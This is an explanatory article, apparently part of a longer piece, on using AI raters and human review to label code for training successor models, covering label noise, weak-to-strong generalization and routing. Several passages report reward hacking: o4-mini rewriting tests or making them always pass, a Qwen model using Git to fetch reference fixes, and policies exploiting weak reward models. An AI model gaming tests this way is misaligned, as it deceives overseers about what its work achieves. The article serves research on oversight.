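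3. A newer model (the student) trains on the programs that remain, or on preference pairs from the ranking.
4. The student becomes the teacher and rater for the next model.

Companies already do most of this. Their published training methods differ mainly in how much information they add from outside the models, through human labels or tests.

### Six rounds of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail an early version of the loop in which models help train their successors. Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared responses from the latest models, and those models also wrote new training examples. A model usually wrote 10 to 30 responses to a request, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons chose the best.

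Meta found that, for code, training on a larger model's output clearly improved its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on that model's own output didn't help and could even make it worse.

Meta addressed this by running the model's code. The model generated problems based on random code snippets, then wrote solutions and tests for them. When a solution failed a test or an automatic check of its syntax and style, the model received the error and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. This process produced around a million training dialogues. However, after a failed test the model could change either the solution or the test, so a wrong solution could stay in the data if its test required the wrong answer.

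Earlier versions of Llama 3 also rated other code examples, giving up to one point each for correctness and style, and Meta kept only the examples that earned both. At first this lowered benchmark scores, because the filter mostly removed answers to hard problems. Meta then had to revise some answers to the hardest problems until they passed. A strict filter can therefore make a model worse even if every program it keeps is good. People still supplied the preference pairs, but only 6.93% of their comparisons concerned coding.

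### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Older models still write much of the training code. To train Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's Qwen team had Qwen3-Coder, an earlier model with 480 billion parameters, attempt software tasks and removed the failures (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). The model that writes the code can also come from another company. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4 write ten solutions to each of about 18,000 contest problems and dropped the solutions that didn't compile.

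The raters have changed more. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on votes from a public site that compares chatbots, the human labels in HelpSteer3, and some synthetic safety data. The Qwen team used a model that compares pairs of answers against a checklist, and doesn't mention human labels when describing it. DeepSeek has gone furthest, by having its models rate their own answers. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model already did this for open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of raters, from 87.0% to 89.6%. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained is its own rater, and reinforcement learning improves its writing and judging together. DeepSeek says this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

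NVIDIA's experience points to a problem with step 4 of the loop, which is that an older rater is at a disadvantage if each new model is stronger than the last. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA built the reward model on an older Qwen model. By the time of Ultra, it had noticed that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or less capable one, so it built the new reward model on Ultra itself. This was less of a concern for NVIDIA's next model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), because that model has only 120 billion parameters and was rated by a variant of the reward model built on Ultra, which has 550 billion. NVIDIA also added newly collected preference data, but doesn't state who labelled it.

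In these recipes, most of the reward for programming comes from tests. When the Nemotron models are trained on software tasks, they earn a reward only if their change passes the project's tests. The Qwen team took many of its tasks from real pull requests, along with the tests that came with them. People therefore still contribute a lot to these models, though many were only fixing a bug in their own project. The AI raters mostly judge qualities that tests can't check, such as how clearly an answer explains the code.

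### Students that beat their teachers

If a student could only copy, each generation would be at best as good as the last. The published scores show that students can do better:

| Student | Benchmark | Older teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | LiveCodeBench | 44.93 | 58.93 |
| | Aider Polyglot | 60.40 | 66.20 |
| | FullStackBench, English | 62.54 | 60.58 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SWE-bench Pro | 49.66 | 51.78 |
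| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.78 | 60.67 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 73.93 | 71.10 |

The students' results don't come only from their teachers. Qwen3-Next, a general model built on the same base as Qwen3-Coder-Next, already scored 51.79 on LiveCodeBench, so about half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's lead over its teacher may come from a better starting point. Nemotron 3.5 Super also learned from other companies' models, and both students trained on tests after learning from their teachers.

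The simplest way to train a student beyond its teacher's level is to filter the teacher's attempts with tests. If a teacher solves a problem in three of ten attempts, tests remove the seven failures, and the student learns only from the three successes. The teacher still has to succeed at least once. For *WEAVE* (2026), a set of coding tasks built from real projects, GLM-5.2 made three attempts at each of 3,200 tasks. Five filters cut the 9,600 attempts to 2,304, which covered 72% of the tasks. The student had no examples for the other 28%, which were probably the harder tasks.

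A model can also be better at choosing between programs than at writing them. NVIDIA had Nemotron 3.5 Super attempt each task five times, then compare its own attempts in pairs and pick one. This raised its score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE. The model compared the attempts using their terminal output as well as their code. NVIDIA used the method to improve answers, not to train a model, but a student model that learned from the chosen attempts would be trained on better work than its teacher's average attempt.

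Plain copying has no such advantage. In the last stage of Nemotron's training, called on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher gives its own probability for each token:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero, so a student that learned perfectly from one teacher would end up with the same probabilities as that teacher. NVIDIA uses several teachers, each specialised in a different area, so the student can become better overall than any one of them. But the coding teacher learned its skill from tests, and distillation only transfers that skill to the student.

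### What happens to wrong labels

Suppose that 80% of careful developers prefer program B to program A, and that an AI rater reproduces their choices but flips 10% of the labels at random. The share of labels in favour of B is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model trained on many such labels would still score B above the other program, but the gap between their scores would be 1.05 instead of 1.39. Because of the noise, it takes almost twice as many labels to be equally sure that B is ahead. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels.

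Repeated copying is worse. Suppose each generation copies its predecessor's labels exactly and adds 10% new random flips. A label is then correct if it was correct and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and flipped back:

new accuracy = 0.9 × old accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − old accuracy)

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, then to 75.6%. After ten generations it is 55%, little better than a coin toss.

Real training can avoid this decline because a student can learn a rule that fits most of the labels instead of memorising each one. If the teacher usually prefers programs that handle an empty list, and its mistakes follow no pattern, the rule "handle the empty list" fits the labels better than any other rule the student could learn. The student can then apply that rule even to pairs the teacher got wrong, and the next generation starts from labels that are more than 90% accurate. Fresh tests or human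 labels can also correct the rule in each round.

### Weak teachers, strong students

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much of this happens in practice. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. The result is a share of the gap between the two:

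gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

When a teacher at the level of GPT-2 labelled data for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score on language tasks. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. On the preference pairs used for ChatGPT's reward models, which most resemble the labels in the loop, students usually recovered only about 10%.

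Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, as expected from the argument about rules, but they still copied some. When the teacher was much weaker, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels, even before finishing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, based on theory, that the teacher has to be accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

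Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher. This helped a lot with chess puzzles, a little with language tasks, and not at all with reward modelling. Rewarding the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the teacher, worked better on language tasks. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this idea with a classifier that predicts which questions the student can already answer, so the student needs the teacher only for the others. The classifier partly generalized to new kinds of question.

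These models are old, and successive releases are much closer in ability than GPT-2 and GPT-4, which should make the loop easier than the experiment. But on the preference pairs, students almost never recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, even when the two models were close in size. The experiment also had no tests to correct the teacher, so its results are most relevant to qualities like readability, which the loop has no tests for either.

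### A model that rates itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model for every role except inventing new requests. They first trained Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example ratings that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new request and scored them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO.

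| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rating | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better rater without any new examples of rating, as the loop requires. But the win rates were based on GPT-4's judgments, which may have been influenced by the responses more than doubling in length. On mathematics, code and reasoning, the score rose only from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

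A simplified version shows why a closed loop runs out of things to learn. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. Put that reward into the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with β = 1, and the result is

q(y) = p₀(y)² / Z

A model that writes program A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time would write A 94% of the time after one round and 99.6% after two. This is useful if the model's most common answer is right. Here, A is the version of `average` that crashes on an empty list, and nothing in the loop could reveal the bug.

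### Why shared errors are worse

If the wrong labels have a common cause, such as a rater that favors programs with reassuring comments, the student can predict the labels better by favoring those programs too. It therefore learns to do this along with the good rules.

Training then steers the policy towards the error. With the earlier scores and β = 1, one round raises program C, the one with the false comment, from one response in a thousand to about 1%, which hardly matters. But in a loop, the next round starts from the new model, and the KL penalty measures the distance from there. If every new rater inherits the mistake, C's share grows:

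| Rounds | Share of program C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 67% |

A random mistake would have favoured a different program each time, and the rounds would partly cancel out.

Filtering doesn't remove errors that the filter can't detect. For *Countdown-Code* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote example solutions to a puzzle task. When it couldn't find a correct one, it sometimes rewrote the test or made it always return true. The researchers kept only examples that passed, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained were cheats. In the Qwen team's software training, the model learned to use Git commands to fetch the developers' original fix, even after the team had removed the obvious ways to get it. The model found more ways as it became more capable, until the team blocked such commands.

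### Tests, other model families and fresh human labels

Tests are the strongest safeguard, as long as they come from outside the loop. Some of the Qwen team's tests come from its own models by majority vote, which carries the risk of shared mistakes described earlier. The order of the checks also matters. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for training an agent that writes code to work with databases, first runs each program and rejects it if it fails or returns nothing useful. A panel of AI raters then checks whether the code matches the request, so no rater can approve a program that didn't run. This process cut more than 100,000 attempts to 15,100.

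Using raters from different model families helps if they make different mistakes. If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If half of each rater's errors come from a blind spot that all three share, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more raters cannot bring that below 5%. Model families may share many blind spots because they are trained on each other's output. Nemotron 3.5 Super was trained on examples from Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, so none of those would be a fully independent judge of it.

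There is little direct evidence on how much a second model family adds. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compared critics from the same family with critics from another by the share of planted bugs the resulting tests caught. On three of the four programs, both kinds reached at least 98.6%, too high for a difference to show. Using another family is still a sensible and easy precaution against self-preference.

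Fresh human input can correct an error that every model shares, and that input can be a task instead of a label. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), Surge AI, which sells human data, trained Nemotron on tasks built by experts, and the model's average pass rate on an office automation benchmark rose from about 15% to 27.5%. Tasks that target readability have no automatic check, so developers would still have to compare programs, preferably ones written by the newest model, as in Meta's rounds.

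A few hundred such labels are enough to detect a general decline. With 400, the margin of error is three to four percentage points, so a fall in the AI rater's accuracy from 90% to 82% would be visible. A rare fault is much harder to catch this way. If the new model writes program C one time in a thousand, a random sample of 400 programs has a two-in-three chance of not containing it.

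## Which cases should humans still review?

Developers can label only a small share of the pairs in a large training run, and a random sample would mostly contain pairs the AI rater already gets right. Routing means choosing which pairs go to a human rater and which to an AI rater, with the aim of improving on random selection.

An invented example shows what it can gain. An AI rater labels 100,000 pairs and gets 10,000 of them wrong. The team sends the 10,000 pairs about which the rater was least confident to developers, who are right 90% of the time:

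| | Pairs | Errors by the AI rater | Errors after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident, sent to developers | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| All others, AI label kept | 90,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |

In CodePrefBench, three developers spent a combined 23.4 minutes on each pair. At that rate, the review takes 3,900 hours. Having developers label everything would take 39,000 hours and, at the same accuracy, still leave 10,000 errors. Sending them a random 10,000 pairs wouldn't reduce the number of errors, because they would correct about 900 and introduce about 900 new ones. The review helps only because it selects pairs on which the AI rater is often wrong and the developers are usually right.

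### Signs of a hard pair

The most obvious sign that a human should review a case is that the AI rater has low confidence in its answer. A team can read the probability the rater assigns to its answer, or ask it how sure it is, but both figures tend to be too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo's probabilities missed its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points on chat responses. They cut this error to about 10 points by asking the model five times, each time with a few labels from a different human annotator as examples, and averaging the answers. With this method, confidence is lower when the five answers disagree.

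Another sign is an answer that changes with the order of the programs. *Rehearse* (2026), which uses an AI judge to pick promising modifications in automated research, counts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. This cut the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but left the order-sensitive pairs undecided. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, keep more of the information. They average the probability *p* that the rater gives to one response over both orders, then calculate

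uncertainty = −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)]

The uncertainty is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. For the two versions of `average`, the rater's probabilities for A were 0.6 and 0.2, so their average, *p*, is 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.67. A person should review that pair, and also any pair where the rater is 95% sure of whichever program comes first. Each answer in such a pair looks confident by itself, but the uncertainty is at its highest because *p* is 0.5.

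A team can also compare different models' answers to decide which cases a developer should review. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues compared models on ten tasks that involve judging code or related text in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024). On tasks where the models agreed more with each other, they generally agreed more with people too. The exception was judging whether a summary of a function was concise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with people at only 0.21. People agreed with each other at only 0.24, so they had little common standard for the models to match. Disagreement between models is a good reason to ask a developer, but models may agree only because they share a bias.

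These signs help estimate whether the AI label is wrong, but not whether a human label would be better. Miranda and colleagues address the second question in *Hybrid Preferences*. They train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mix of human and AI labels, then search for the mix with the best predicted performance. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) is a theoretical study of a similar problem, how to spend a fixed budget on different kinds of human judgement. For code, even a rough estimate of where human labels are better would help. In CodePrefBench, three developers beat the best AI rater by 16 points on correctness but trailed it by 40 on security, so an uncertain security pair may not be worth a general developer's time.

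### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) make the boldest claim for routing. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), they report matching full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. They look for pairs on which a reward model disagrees with its own training labels.

Such disagreement is possible because a reward model learns the general patterns in its labels and not every random slip. The method uses this as follows:

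1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, it takes the score of the response that GPT-4o chose, subtracts the score of the other, and sorts the pairs by the result.
3. At the top of the list, the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and the team trusts the labels. At the very bottom it strongly disagrees, and the team reverses the labels without asking anybody.
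4. People label a batch of pairs, starting where the reversals stop.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones. It counts each human label four times, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs at first and fewer in later rounds.
6. The new reward model sorts the pairs again, and the process repeats.

The team ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, and each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole. After six rounds for dialogue and seven for summaries, the last reward model labelled the full dataset, and the team trained a small Qwen model on the result with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred its responses to those of the same model before DPO:

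| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF clearly made better use of human labels than random selection did. The claim that it matches full human labelling is weaker, because nobody labelled anything for this experiment. The team took the labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, reversed those that conflicted with the model's predictions (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as correct. The simulated human raters therefore never made a mistake, even on the hardest pairs. The reversals also fitted the labels to what a reward model can learn, and RLTHF relies on a reward model to find errors.

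The team did not test the method on code, where it may work less well. Two long programs can differ only in a `<` that should be `<=`, and a reward model may not detect anything in such a pair that conflicts with the AI label. The method also can't catch mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them too and ranks the wrong labels at the top of the list, among the trusted ones.

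### How confident is confident enough?

In the invented example, the team sent the least confident tenth of the pairs to developers because that was what it could afford. Jung and colleagues start from the accuracy that the team needs. Their method guarantees that

P(the AI label matches the human majority, given that the AI rater answers) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the highest rate of disagreement that the team will accept. People first label a calibration set, usually of 500 pairs. The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the labels above the threshold disagree with people, and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be given the size of the sample. It stops before this upper limit exceeds α. The guarantee can fail if the calibration set happens to be unrepresentative, but the team chooses the probability of this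 too, and Jung and colleagues set it at 10%.

To save money, a cheap model labels each pair first, and the pair goes to a stronger model only if the cheap one isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no label. On chat responses, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the models labelled 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it had to label all of them. If the same 36.8% of the 100,000 pairs of code were left unlabelled, developers would need over 14,000 hours to label those pairs by hand.

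Badshah and colleagues use a simpler rule. If the AI rater answers *n* of the calibration pairs, it may get at most α*n* − 1 of them wrong. With α at 10% and 200 answers, that allows 19 errors. The team lowers its standard for accepting answers as far as this limit permits. In tests on chat and general preference data, the error rate among accepted labels was 9.7% to 9.9%. The rule's guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so it is less informative about the particular set a team has.

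Both guarantees are about agreement with developers rather than code quality, so an AI rater that misses a bug counts as correct if most developers miss it too. The guaranteed rate is also an average, so the rater could be wrong about every program with a particular rare fault and still meet the target. Finally, the calibration pairs have to resemble the later ones, which is a strong assumption in training because the policy keeps changing. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some models and tested on responses from others, and the guarantee held, but those models hadn't been trained to score well with the rater. A team should probably draw a new calibration set whenever the policy has changed much.

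### Does routing beat the AI rater alone?

Having people review the cases where an AI was least confident improved accuracy in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People and an AI checked whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised the overall score to 89.3%.

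Two later studies, neither on code, tested a wider range of tasks and had much less success. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The raters were not specialists, and on the questions where GPT-5 mini was least confident, they scored 28.4% while the model scored 37.7%. Sending those questions to people without also checking whether the person or the model was more likely to be right would have lowered accuracy.

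In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on eight datasets, where people and models were about equally accurate. People were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a router that always chose correctly between the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The routers they tested were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources, even when the team picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results. The available signs were too weak to show when people knew something the model didn't.

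There is less evidence on code. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, lists automatically referring low-confidence ratings to people as an opportunity for future work. It also lists the best ratio of AI raters to experts as an open problem.

Ahmed and colleagues come closest to a direct test, though their raters judged things like function summaries and fixes for analyzer warnings, not pairs of programs to train on. They replaced one human rating per item with GPT-4's, beginning with the items on which it was most confident. On seven of the ten tasks, they could do this for every item without noticeably changing how well the raters agreed. On the other three, they could do it for 50% to 60% of items. This would save up to a third of the human work. But they advise against replacing all the raters of an item. On most tasks, GPT-4 sometimes contradicted the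 human majority even on the 10% of items where it was most confident. These were 2024 models, and current ones should do better.

A newer experiment, reported in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026), used actual pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug. In the system it tested, one agent gives an opinion of each program, a second turns the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks them. The program with more confirmed claims wins. The system often checked the same claims for both programs, so it could not tell them apart. Withholding a verdict in those cases raised its accuracy from 20.7% to 36.9% on the remaining half of the pairs. It withheld a verdict on 62% of the hard pairs and 38% of the easy ones, so identical claims do indicate difficulty. But the same small model, asked only which program was correct, answered every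 pair and got 73.4% right. A team should therefore try a better rater before building a system to pass a weak rater's uncertain cases to humans.

### Errors that never reach a person

In the invented example, 6,000 of the 7,000 remaining errors are in pairs where the AI rater was confident. No developer sees these pairs, so making the reviewers more accurate wouldn't remove any of those errors. They are also likely to be more harmful than the rest, because confident errors often share a cause, and training amplifies errors that do.

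A random audit can at least show how many there are. The team draws pairs at random from the 90,000 that it didn't route and has developers label them without seeing the AI label. The share on which they disagree with the AI rater is not its error rate, because the auditors make mistakes too. Call the true share of wrong AI labels *w* and the auditors' error rate *e*. An auditor disagrees with the AI rater when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

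*d* = *w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e*

Here *w* is 6,000 out of 90,000, or 6.7%. With *e* at 10%, the auditors would disagree with 15.3% of the labels, more than twice the true error rate. Solving for *w* gives the correction:

*w* = (*d* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

and (0.153 − 0.1) / 0.8 is 6.7% again. This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from AI judges. The general version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) allows different error rates for the two kinds of mistake, which is useful if auditors miss bad labels more often than they object to good ones.

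With 1,000 audits, the margin of error is about ±2.8 points. The audits would take 390 hours, and the team would learn that between 3,500 and 8,500 of the unrouted labels are wrong. Halving the margin would take four times as many audits.

That margin holds only if the team knows *e* exactly. If the auditors' error rate is 12% but the team believes it is 10%, the estimate will be 8.8% instead of 6.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction magnifies such mistakes when the checker is weak, because the correction then divides by a small number. With auditors who are wrong 40% of the time, the divisor is 0.2 and the margin for 1,000 audits grows to about ±15 points, too wide to be useful. A team can measure *e* by adding pairs to the audit whose correct answer it knows from thorough tests, as long as these are about as hard as the other pairs.

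The formula also works only if auditors are no more likely to be wrong when the AI rater is wrong. This is doubtful for code, since both can miss a well-hidden bug. Suppose the auditors still misjudge 10% of the pairs that the AI rater got right, but half of those that it got wrong. They would then disagree with 12.7% of the labels, and the corrected error rate would be 3.3%, half the true rate. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlap with models' errors, with a correlation of 0.41. Two models' errors overlapped even more, at 0.60, so a human auditor is a more independent check than a second model.

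When an auditor disagrees with the AI rater, a second developer should review the pair before anyone changes the label. Of the 153 disagreements in 1,000 audits, about 60 would be errors by the AI rater and 93 would be errors by the auditors, so replacing every disputed AI label with the auditor's would introduce more errors than it fixed. The team can also check what the AI rater's confirmed errors have in common. If many involve multithreaded code, for example, the team can send all such pairs to developers, however confident the AI rater is.

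### When people find the pair hard too

The example's assumption that developers are right on 90% of the routed pairs is optimistic, because pairs that confuse an AI rater tend to confuse people as well. On the chat pairs that Jung and colleagues' models declined to label, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the models labelled. The AI rater in the example gets 60% of the routed pairs right, so if developers also got 60% right, their 3,900 hours of work would be wasted. If they matched the 71.3% accuracy of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, routing would leave about 8,900 errors in all, not 7,000.

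Some pairs are hard to judge because finding the better program takes work. Both programs should first be run on more tests, since a test that only one of them passes can identify the better one without a developer. Specialists should then review the pairs that remain. Someone who works on databases every day should be better at spotting a faulty transaction than a general programmer, but the routing studies used general raters from the site Prolific, so they can't show how much specialists would add.

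More time may help less than one would expect. Shi and colleagues found that people were not consistently more accurate when they took much longer. Extra time probably helps more with code, because a developer can use it to run the program.

AI assistance can make routing worse if it shows people the answer they are supposed to check. When Shi and colleagues' raters saw three candidate answers from a model, their accuracy on the questions Claude Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. These are the only questions where a human answer can correct the model. A critic's list of faults carries a similar risk for developers.

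Jain and colleagues found a better arrangement by comparing nine kinds of assistance on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing raters the search results and quotations that the AI had collected, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Using the majority vote of raters with this help brought the overall score after routing to 91.3%. The equivalent for code might be test results, error messages and a recording of the program running, with no opinion attached, though nobody seems to have tried this for routed pairs of programs. The benefit may be temporary. When the same pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

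Other pairs, such as those that differ only in the amount of commenting, have no right answer, so neither a specialist nor more time will settle them. The team can record the raters' disagreement as a soft label, or choose a house style and add it to the AI rater's instructions to cover every similar pair. A developer's decision about one hard pair can also guide the labels of many others. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, several AI raters label each new pair after seeing the most similar pairs that people have already labelled, so a developer's mistake can spread too.
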